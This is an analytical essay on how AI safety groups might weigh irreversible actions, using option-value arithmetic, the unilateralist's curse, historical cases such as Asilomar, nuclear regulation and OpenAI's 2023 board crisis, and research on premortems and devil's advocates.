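In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, preserving a forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while waiting and then clearing it is worth 140. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and clearing the forest immediately is worth 200. Preserving it forever is worth 190 on average, so an ordinary comparison favours clearing it immediately. But an owner who waits can keep the forest if it is valuable and clear it if it isn't, which is worth 230 on average. Henry, whose own example was a ring road through the public forests around Paris, proved more generally that planners who replace uncertain values with averages make irreversible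 choices too often.

The same arithmetic applies to a safety group considering a step it can't take back. Suppose the step yields +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Its expected value is 6 − 4.8, or +1.2, so the group should take it if the only alternative is to do nothing. But suppose the group can also wait and find out which case holds, and waiting loses it 1 in either case. It will then act only in the good case, which avoids the expected loss of 4.8 and raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 − 1, or +5.

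The gain from waiting depends on learning something. If the group waits and learns nothing, it loses 1 to the delay and is left with 0.2. Waiting is worthwhile only if the group has at least a 21 percent chance of finding out the answer. As Schubert and Garfinkel point out, reversibility has no value to people who are already certain, or to people who will never know more than they do now. Ben Bernanke gave the corresponding rule for business in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), that a firm should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected information is worth.

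If the group could undo the step, it might do better to act immediately. Let c be the total loss from a mistake, including the effort of undoing it and the harm done before anyone noticed. Acting now is worth 6 − 0.4c, which is more than the 5 from waiting if c is below 2.5. So a step that is easy to undo can be better than waiting, but only if people notice mistakes quickly.

This assumes that nobody else acts in the meantime. Suppose a careless rival acts first with probability q, leaving the group with a loss of 20. Waiting is now worth 5(1 − q) − 20q, or 5 − 25q. This is more than 1.2 only if q is below about 15 percent, so even a modest risk that a rival will act first can justify hurrying.

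However, the 15 percent figure assumes that the group can stop the rival by acting first. If the rival is just as likely to act whether or not the group goes first, acting now is worth only 1.2 − 20q, and waiting is better as long as q is below 76 percent. So people who say they must hurry before somebody worse gets there need to explain how hurrying would stop that person. In AI, moving first might instead encourage competitors by showing them what is possible.

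Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but lets the planet warm.

It is unclear how much option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests which found that option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests were worth to other countries. There are few other estimates. The theory is also less settled for choices of degree, such as how much land to clear, than for all-or-nothing choices. Some economists have found cases where the prospect of learning makes it right to commit more now, though Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the genuine exceptions are probably unimportant. Schubert and Garfinkel would first consider a strategy's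 expected value assuming nobody ever abandons it, since a large enough advantage in that value can outweigh any loss of options. They add that people tend to be overconfident, and so to underestimate how many options a decision will remove.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Pausing a training run is the most reversible move in the table, and Anthropic recently tried something close to it. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic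 would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training earlier in the year, but in response to a security breach.

The six-week delay probably does little to postpone dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgments could be right,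 since a late product can lose a company a lot of business without slowing its research much.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If it did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be delayed by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates all depend on the same model of AI progress, so their rough agreement does not independently confirm them.

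The security work done during the delay may be a better reason for it than the postponement itself. A developer can't get a model's weights back once somebody steals them, just as it couldn't if it had published them. Suppose a theft would do 100 times as much harm as the delay. The delay is worthwhile if the work done in those six weeks reduces the chance of theft by more than one percentage point.

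Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic gave anything up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody would probably expose a fake pause, which may be true but is weak verification.

### Whether people undo caution

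A temporary restriction is reversible only if somebody eventually lifts it, and the history of technology includes examples of both outcomes.

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), they recommended matching the containment for each experiment to its supposed risk. The National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into guidelines in June 1976.

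These guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, so proposals to loosen them could look like attempts to break the rules. NIH still issued a revised version in January 1979. Fredrickson wrote about the exemption of experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the bacterial strain laboratories used most, in *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*. More exemptions followed in the early 1980s. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* attributes the relaxation to a better understanding of the risks. The episode probably delayed the research by two or three years at most. According to Scheffler (2025) in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, local rules around Boston even helped the new biotechnology industry operate.

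Caution about nuclear power, by contrast, has lasted more than forty years. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators added many safety requirements and removed few of them for decades. They approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, partly because orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed and costs rose. In 2010 Germany relaxed its plan to close its reactors, but it reversed itself after the Fukushima accident the next year and shut the last three in 2023. In 2025 President Trump ordered the American regulator to reconsider the radiation model behind many of its rules, so even this caution may not be permanent.

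The difference probably has several causes. Biologists could do thousands of cheap experiments, and within a few years they had good evidence that their early fears were exaggerated. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that a regulator learns very little from ten years without one, and a single accident can reverse any loosening of the rules. Many of the scientists who had asked for the DNA rules also wanted to get back to work, and the public could hardly accuse them of never having cared about safety. The legal form of the rules also mattered. *Pathogen Security* notes that guidelines can change along with scientific judgments of risk, and argues that biologists avoided restrictive legislation by acting early.

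Two cases can't show how often people reverse cautious decisions, but they suggest that an AI restriction is more likely to be temporary if an agency can revise it without a new statute and if evidence about the danger arrives quickly. Evidence about misuse may arrive quickly because models have so many users, but evidence about a rare loss of control may be more like the nuclear case, where years without a disaster prove little. However, AI companies have more money and political influence than the reactor builders of the 1980s, so forty years of unnecessary restrictions is harder to imagine.

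### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that societies face a dilemma over new technologies. Societies can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which worried most about the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. Nobody foresaw how thoroughly people would rebuild their towns and working lives around cars.

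A serious objection to waiting for information is that the ability to use it may disappear in the meantime. Suppose that a rule on AI would cost 2 units to introduce today and has a 50 percent chance of preventing 10 units of harm. Introducing it now is worth 5 − 2, or 3. In a year, legislators will know whether they need the rule, but it will cost more because companies and customers will rely on the unregulated product. If the new cost is c, waiting is worth 0.5 × (10 − c), which is more than 3 only if c is below 4, twice today's cost.

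Collingridge argued that societies could keep some control over technology by favouring technologies whose faults show early and are easy to correct, which means choosing reversibility at the design stage. AI developers can sometimes do this and still learn almost as much. A company that runs a model on its own computers can learn a great deal about how people misuse it, and can still withdraw it. The company might learn somewhat more by publishing the weights, but it could then no longer withdraw the model in response to what it learned.

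Another response is to build the means of control before deciding whether to use them. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed in 2026, says that society may need "the option to buy time" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. This is very close to what economists call buying an option, since governments would pay for the tools now and decide later whether to slow down. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

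The dilemma is even harder to escape for AI than for cars, because AI may improve a great deal within months. If people come to depend on AI faster than they learn about it, the best time to act may be before anyone can show that action is necessary. In that case, preferring reversible moves is a reason to adopt provisional rules early, like those that followed Asilomar, rather than wait for proof.

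### Commitments have to be hard to break

Some moves work only because they are hard to reverse. Suppose two companies would each gain 4 if both paused, but a company that paused alone would lose 6. If p is the probability that the other company will keep its pause, the expected value of pausing is 4p − 6(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 60 percent. If either company can resume whenever it likes, neither may be confident enough to pause. Inspections and heavy penalties might raise p to 90 percent, and the expected value of pausing would then be 3. The companies gain the option of a joint pause by giving up the freedom to resume alone.

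This is a weakness of voluntary delays such as Anthropic's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made the same point about earlier temporary slowdowns when he told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic has similarly said that a global pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

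Anthropic drew loosely on arms control for intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of this kind and let each other's inspectors watch, which made the treaty hard to break secretly. Rebuilding the missiles would have taken years, so the treaty was also hard to break suddenly, and this made the promise believable. But either country could leave on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2019.

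A binding commitment is dangerous when the people who made it were wrong, and it also binds people who were never asked. Eckerström Liedholm observes in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions* that we might not want future people with worse values to be able to undo our work, but would want people with better knowledge to be able to. It is hard to write a rule that distinguishes these two groups. A movement that feels sure of its values will also tend to think that anyone who wants to reverse its work has worse values.

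Schubert and Garfinkel describe a less obvious danger of flexibility. A movement that keeps getting chances to take an irreversible step will almost certainly take it eventually, as long as the probability each time stays above some minimum greater than zero. Even at 2 percent a year, the chance of taking the step within fifty years is about 64 percent. If the step is giving up on honesty, a movement that reconsiders it every year will probably lose its reputation and find it very hard to recover. A firm integrity norm therefore removes the option of dishonesty but preserves the options that depend on a good reputation.

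In other cases, groups can limit who may change a commitment, and on what grounds, without making it permanent. A pause on training might bind each company but lapse unless an international body renewed it every year. No company could leave out of fear of a competitor, but all of them could resume if the danger proved exaggerated. The companies could also agree in advance on the evidence that would end the pause. But every renewal would give companies that wanted to resume another chance to lobby against the pause, and one success would end it.

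## Acting with others instead of alone

A group can decide against an irreversible step after long thought and still see it happen, because somebody else was free to take it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, or help someone make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, and it happens too often because whoever most overestimates its value will take it.

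Suppose a step is harmful, and each person who could take it has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it good. If only one person can take it, the harm happens 5 percent of the time. If twenty people can, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. The chance that at least one takes the step is therefore 64 percent, and it already exceeds 50 percent with fourteen people.

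The curse can arise even if none of the twenty is selfish or reckless. Yudkowsky's case for injunctions was partly about biased judgment, but the errors here can be unbiased, as likely to be too low as too high. Someone who has honestly examined their own motives is therefore still exposed to the curse.

Bostrom and colleagues' model is a little more general. A step has a true value V, and each of N actors sees V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x, the chance that at least one actor thinks a harmful step is good is

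P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the step is worth −1, a single actor has a 16 percent chance of taking it. The chance that at least one actor takes it rises to about 50 percent with four actors and 58 percent with five. A step worth −3 is so obviously bad that the chance is less than 1 percent with five actors. But it is 74 percent with a thousand, which matters for anything that many people can do from a laptop.

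The paper's clearest historical case is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have done it in the 1850s. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two brought from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

### When people make the same mistake

The 64 percent figure depends on independent errors, but people who work on the same problem rarely judge it independently. Suppose the twenty people get their opinions from four newsletters, each with a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The group then has only four independent judgments, and the chance that somebody takes the harmful step falls to 19 percent. If all twenty read the same newsletter, it falls to 5 percent.

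This makes shared opinions look safer than they are, because sharing opinions also makes agreement less informative. If twenty people judge independently, a majority will wrongly approve the step less than once in a billion times. If they take their opinions from four newsletters, that happens about once in 2,000 times, and with one newsletter, once in 20. A movement whose members all trust the same few writers therefore suffers less from the curse, but it also gains much less by taking a vote.

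If five actors in the model share their estimates and average them, most of the random errors cancel, and the chance of taking the step worth −1 drops from 58 percent to about 1 percent. However, telling everyone the facts is sometimes the step in dispute, as with the HIV discovery. People may also still disagree after hearing the same facts.

### Pooling judgments and deferring to a procedure

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. When any one person in a group could act for the common good, each should become less willing to act alone, by enough to offset the group's tendency to act too often. People can do this by pooling what they know, correcting their own estimates, or deferring to a procedure regardless of what they privately believe. Deferring does not require anyone to change their mind, so the dissenting scientist could keep arguing for publication as long as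 the discovery stayed secret.

The procedure can be almost arbitrary. Letting only the tallest person decide removes the curse, although the group is then subject to that person's errors. More sensible options are following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote or, where people cannot communicate, acting only if you think a majority would approve. The table shows results for five actors, calculated from the paper's model.

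| Who decides | Chance of taking a step worth −1 | Chance of taking a step worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | over 99.9% |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| The group averages its estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Everyone must agree | under 0.1% | 42% |

People can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking before they act what the step would be worth if their estimate were the highest of all. If four other laboratories could have published your finding and none has, that is some evidence that they saw a danger you missed, or that they never made the discovery. If the model assumes that good and bad steps are equally common, an actor with one potential rival should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and an actor with three only on an estimate above 1. With four actors, this lowers the chance that any of them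 takes the step worth −1 from about 50 to 9 percent.

There seems to be no published laboratory experiment on the unilateralist's curse. The nearest evidence is about the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to pay too much because the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the prize. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-examines a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which a buyer bids for a company whose value only the seller knows. The company is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to the seller, but the seller accepts only bids that at least match the seller's value, so an accepted bid is a sign that the company is not worth very much.

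In one version of the game, a buyer who allowed for what the seller's behaviour implied would bid 3.00, and a buyer who ignored it would bid 3.56. Real buyers bid even more. In another version, a buyer who ignored it would bid too little, 0.81 instead of 1.00, and real buyers bid even less. So the buyers failed to consider what they could infer from the seller's behaviour, and were not simply overconfident. A lone actor has to make the same kind of inference to escape the unilateralist's curse. The buyers were playing for themselves rather than the common good, but altruism seems unlikely to make the reasoning easier. This is a reason to rely on votes and rules more than on each person to correct their own judgement.

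A group that votes on whether to take a step must decide who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues first suggest the people capable of taking the step, then point out that this excludes anyone who could have become capable but thought the step was a bad idea. In AI, a vote among frontier developers would exclude people who refused to start such a company because they considered it too dangerous. Letting everyone affected vote would include them, but it is rarely practical. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether someone who intends to ignore an unfavourable result should have a vote.

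### The case for dissenters

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Much of what is now regarded as progress was started by people whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, the papers would have stayed secret. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted that the principle seems to tell Galileo to obey the Church, and called this "embarrassing".

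They reply that people may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget the more numerous ones who did not. They add that the verdict on Ellsberg's case changes if the public gets a vote. Or past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped by pushing people closer to the right amount of independence.

The draft also raises the possibility that past dissenters were lucky. Luck would normally average out over thousands of separate gambles on science, but these may have amounted to one large gamble on whether new knowledge is good for people, which happened to turn out well. If so, people should adopt the principle now. But if the curse was offsetting too much deference, and people are still too deferential, the principle would make things worse.

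*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people still defer to others. They conform by reflex, stay loyal to friends, and punish dissenters with anything from prison to a lack of funding. Finding a better way of doing things is hard even without these pressures. The essay's examples of useful dissent include Oskar Schindler, who protected Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands. It recommends that anyone who wants to stop a project describe the specific harm it would do instead of appealing to a general rule against acting alone.

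This recommendation is sensible where the harm can be described openly, but the examples are weaker evidence against the curse than they seem. The model describes people who want the same thing and disagree about how to get it, and Schindler and the Nazis did not want the same thing. A commenter on the essay made this point about Galileo and Ellsberg, whose opponents had different values or something to hide. Semmelweis is a better example, because other doctors also wanted their patients to live. But hand-washing was easy to try and easy to stop, and it would have done little harm if Semmelweis had been wrong.

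Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse and asks where it matters. Many institutions expect individual errors and catch them later. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should send it on for testing even if a computer model warns of side effects, because the later stages exist to detect them. Most new businesses are mistakes, but society gains from having many people try. Armstrong expects the curse to do most damage where there is a small risk of enormous harm, where regulation is weak, or where the technology is too new to have rules. Armstrong thought that future AI would meet all three conditions but that the AI of 2016 did not.

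So a rule against acting alone is most useful where nobody can correct a dissenter's mistakes afterwards, and dissent is most useful elsewhere. A commenter on the essay summarised a way to keep much of the benefit of both: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." People would form their own opinions and argue for them, which keeps their errors independent, but would let the group decide about drastic steps. However, a group that disapproves of acting alone may also come to disapprove of thinking alone, and its votes would then no longer be informative.

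### When one refusal is enough

The curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block a good step. If twenty parties must all agree to the step, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues point to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes only serve the national interest, but a country may also sincerely misjudge what a resolution would do.

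A worldwide pause in AI development would have this structure if it held only while every leading developer took part. The company most pessimistic about the pause would decide whether it held, even if the others were right to want it. A group that responds to the first curse by requiring everyone's consent therefore trades it for the second. In the table, requiring unanimity almost always prevents the harmful step, but it also prevents the good one more than half the time.

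According to *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, earlier theory and experiments had also established that unanimity is a poor way for committees to combine what their members know. The paper proposes an exception for members who personally gain or lose by how they vote. Under majority rule, such members can leave the difficult decision to others, since their own vote will often make no difference. If everyone has to agree, each member is equally responsible for the result and has more reason to speak truthfully.

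The right voting rule depends on which error is worse. It makes sense to let a few objections stop the publication of a dangerous method. For a pause, it makes more sense to let a large majority go ahead and press the rest to join, if the pause is still useful without them.

### Gathering power and provoking resistance

Agreement among allies doesn't reassure people outside the group. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, written while he worked at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argues that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, prefer to hire people who share their worries, and try to stop the release of research and model weights.

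Ngo doesn't think seeking power is necessarily wrong, since nobody gets much done without some power. But he thinks AI safety seeks it more than most advocacy movements do. Its members care unusually strongly about results, and power is an obvious way to get them. They also feel that time is short and that nobody else will act, and they have concentrated on persuading elites.

Sincere attempts to save the world and ordinary attempts to control it both begin by acquiring money and influence, so outsiders can't easily tell them apart. They tend to ignore the stated reasons and look at who would gain power. Ngo considers this habit reasonable because people often invent their justifications afterwards. He thinks it leads to several kinds of hostility, including press articles that treat AI safety as a conspiracy, criticism of billionaire funding, and a movement that wants faster progress and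 openly published models.

A group that believes it must ensure a good outcome may try to control anyone who might spoil its plan. When they resist, the group becomes more worried and seeks still more control. Ngo suggests that people instead make contributions that would help if the rest of the world cooperated. He favours work that others are likely to see as legitimate, such as informing the public and designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He would also put less weight on whether officials already worry about AI and more on whether they are competent, because the evidence will worry them soon enough.

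Ngo's list of hostile reactions shows that power-seeking and resistance occurred together, but not that one caused the other. Some companies had commercial reasons to oppose limits on open models, and would have had them however modestly safety groups behaved. The argument that power-seeking provokes resistance is more convincing for bystanders than for competitors.

A reader who later reviewed the post thought it had turned out to be almost irrelevant. In the reader's view, American voters have sorted themselves into such hostile camps that any prominent issue will divide them, and only a different electoral system could prevent this. AI safety advocates need the issue to be prominent to get laws passed, so they have to accept some polarisation.

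If this is right, it undermines part of Ngo's advice, because informing the public, which he considers safe, also makes an issue prominent. But the reader gives no evidence that polarisation was unavoidable, and the claim covers only one kind of resistance. Voters may divide over AI whatever safety groups do, but a legislator's trust in a particular group still depends on how that group behaves. The reader's argument also applies mainly to public campaigns, and much less to attempts to take control of an institution from inside.

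### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 16 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI signed a document dismissing Altman as chief executive. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company and was supposed to put its public mission ahead of profit. Toner has said that Altman withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it, and that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter (Fortune, 2024).

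According to Gizmodo, Toner said the directors told nobody except their legal team, because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the other three, which he sent as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman for the same reason, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his October 2025 testimony for a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo also repeated what she had told him about other executives, and he testified that it "didn't occur" to him to check these stories with them.

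The board announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and it made Murati interim chief executive. She soon began helping Altman return, and the directors replaced her. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, with Murati the first to sign. Sutskever signed it too. Within days Altman was back and three members of the old board had resigned, according to Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*.

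If the directors wanted to bring Altman under the board's control, firing him backfired. Before they acted, the four of them held a majority on the six-member board. Afterwards, most of them had left the board, and Altman had shown that the staff would leave with him.

Yet it was not a simple case of the unilateralist's curse. The four directors acted together, under a procedure that gave them the authority to act. A vote among the people able to take the step had approved it, but one that included the employees would have rejected it by a huge margin. This is the reverse of Ellsberg's case, where the insiders would have refused and a wider public might have agreed. But the board existed partly to overrule the company's staff and investors when the mission required it, and a rule against ever doing so would have defeated that purpose.

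The four votes were also less independent than they looked, because so much of the evidence came from one person. The directors did have other grounds. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told them a safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later found it had approved only one. So their judgment of Altman may have been correct. Their worse mistake was in predicting how other people would react. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", a misjudgment that a few conversations could have corrected.

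Those conversations would have been risky. If each person the board approached had a 10 percent chance of telling Altman, then asking six of the people mentioned in the memo would have carried a 47 percent chance of a leak. When a group seeks advice in secret, any one person it consults can act alone and reveal the secret. If warned, Altman might have changed the board before it could act. Toner says Altman had already tried to have her removed, and Sutskever admits that he himself supported removing her at one point. Sutskever had also waited at least a year for a board majority that was not obviously friendly to Altman, and that majority might not have lasted.

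Consulting the staff would therefore probably not have saved the plan. Some employees might have changed their minds if they had seen the evidence, but they also owned shares whose value depended on the company surviving. The directors could, however, have learned from consulting them that the plan would fail, in time to choose a smaller step such as ordering an independent investigation. One began only after the crisis, when a special committee hired a law firm.

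Murati is the exception. Asking her would have added almost no risk of a leak, because she already knew about the complaints and had supplied many of them. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could make its decision look legitimate, and that she never understood that her own support would have made it look legitimate. Before signing anything, the directors could have asked her whether she would defend the dismissal to the staff.

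The crisis also fits Ngo's account of how outsiders respond to power. The board had the legal authority to act, but the employees attacked its process in their letter, and the board's brief statement gave them little reason to trust its motives. That weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that the other directors were much more open to this than he was. Toner denies that, as well as having arranged the call with Anthropic, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Whoever is right, employees who learned of the talks could easily have concluded that a rival faction was taking over their company. The easiest remedy would have been a fuller public explanation, which the directors could have written with their lawyers during the weeks they spent deliberating, without telling anyone else.

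## Having one's own plans attacked before acting

OpenAI's directors could have tested their plan without telling anyone else by running a premortem, an exercise popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein. Each of the four would have assumed that Altman's dismissal had already failed and written down why. At least one would probably have written that the staff sided with Altman, which would have been a reason to ask Murati whether she would defend the decision. A premortem takes less time and effort than most other ways of having a plan attacked.

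### Who criticises and who has to answer

*The premortem*, a summary of research on the technique, describes Klein's steps. The leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately lists reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the group has recorded them all, and the leader then revises the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent member of a military software team said that the program would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

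A devil's advocate is a group member assigned to argue against the plan, whatever they think of it. A red team is a separate group that tries to make the plan fail, often by playing the opponent. An open prize offers money to anyone who finds a serious mistake.

| Practice | Who criticises | What they can see | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | The people who will carry out the plan | Everything the team knows | The leader, by revising the plan |
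| Devil's advocate | One member, on assignment | Everything the group knows | The group, before it decides |
| Independent red team | People with no stake in the plan | Whatever the sponsor shows them | The sponsor, if the terms require it |
| Open prize | Anyone | Only what is public | The judges, who need only choose winners |

Critics who know the plan well tend to share its assumptions, while outsiders don't share them but may lack the facts. Whether the planners have to act on the criticism matters at least as much. In 2002 the American armed forces held a war game called Millennium Challenge, in which a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy and sank sixteen American ships with missiles and small boats. The sponsor was free to ignore this result. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what the enemy could do, and the American side went on to win.

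### What premortems have been shown to do

*The premortem* points out that participants in a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible, but that the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. The extra reasons might include a plan's fatal flaw or might be padding. The study therefore does not support Klein's 2007 statement that it found that imagining an event has already happened increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", a figure that people who recommend premortems often repeat.

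Later experiments mostly measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five procedures. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students about a university's plan to make people change their passwords after a security breach. Confidence fell more after a premortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, showed no detectable difference between doing the premortem alone and doing it in a group, but a study that small could easily have missed one.

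Lowering people's confidence in their plans is an improvement only if they were overconfident, and it leads to better choices only if their confidence falls more for bad plans than for good ones. Suppose a funder is considering 100 good plans and 100 bad ones. A review that makes everyone nervous might lead it to drop 60 of the bad plans and 50 of the good ones, so that 56 percent of the remaining plans are good. A much more useful review might raise fewer objections and lead the funder to drop the same 60 bad plans but only 10 good ones, so that 69 percent of the rest are good.

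The best evidence that premortems improve plans comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) with 101 experienced managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a torpedo with a new kind of fuse, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes. They were also better at finding the serious problems that the planners of the real project behind the scenario had missed. No team had to carry out its revised plan, but the project's history provided some check on whether the risks were real.

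*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a less encouraging result from three pre-registered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. People predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined succeeding. But they blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

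This is a serious weakness for anyone worried about backfire. A campaign group that imagines its failure may write that the companies out-lobbied it or that China refused to cooperate. Both are possible, but neither would lead the group to ask whether its own report had given someone a dangerous idea. A premortem on backfire should probably start from the narrower assumption that the group's own actions increased the danger. The published experiments did not test this version.

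### Assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments on devil's advocates come closer to measuring decisions. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people decided better when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. Dialectical inquiry, a more elaborate method in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, showed no clear advantage over devil's advocacy. In a 1986 experiment with business students, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that both methods produced better recommendations than seeking consensus. However, the students who had sought consensus were happier with their groups and more willing to accept the decision, so a group may give up a useful critic because meetings are more pleasant without one.

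Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, suspected that pretending to disagree works less well than actually disagreeing. In 2001 Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing a devil's advocate, varying whether the group knew what the advocate really believed. Sincere dissent led to better thinking about the problem than any version of the devil's advocate, even when the group knew that the advocate believed the assigned position. In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. If this effect is common, appointing a critic could make a group more attached to a bad plan.

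These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because Schwenk mostly compared an assigned critic with no critic. An assigned critic seems to be better than none but worse than one who really disagrees. Nemeth's experiments measured the ideas people came up with, not how their decisions turned out, so they don't show how much worse a group's decisions are with an assigned critic than with a real one. But real critics are easy to find in AI safety. A group that wants to place people inside a frontier developer could pay someone who turned down such a job to attack the plan.

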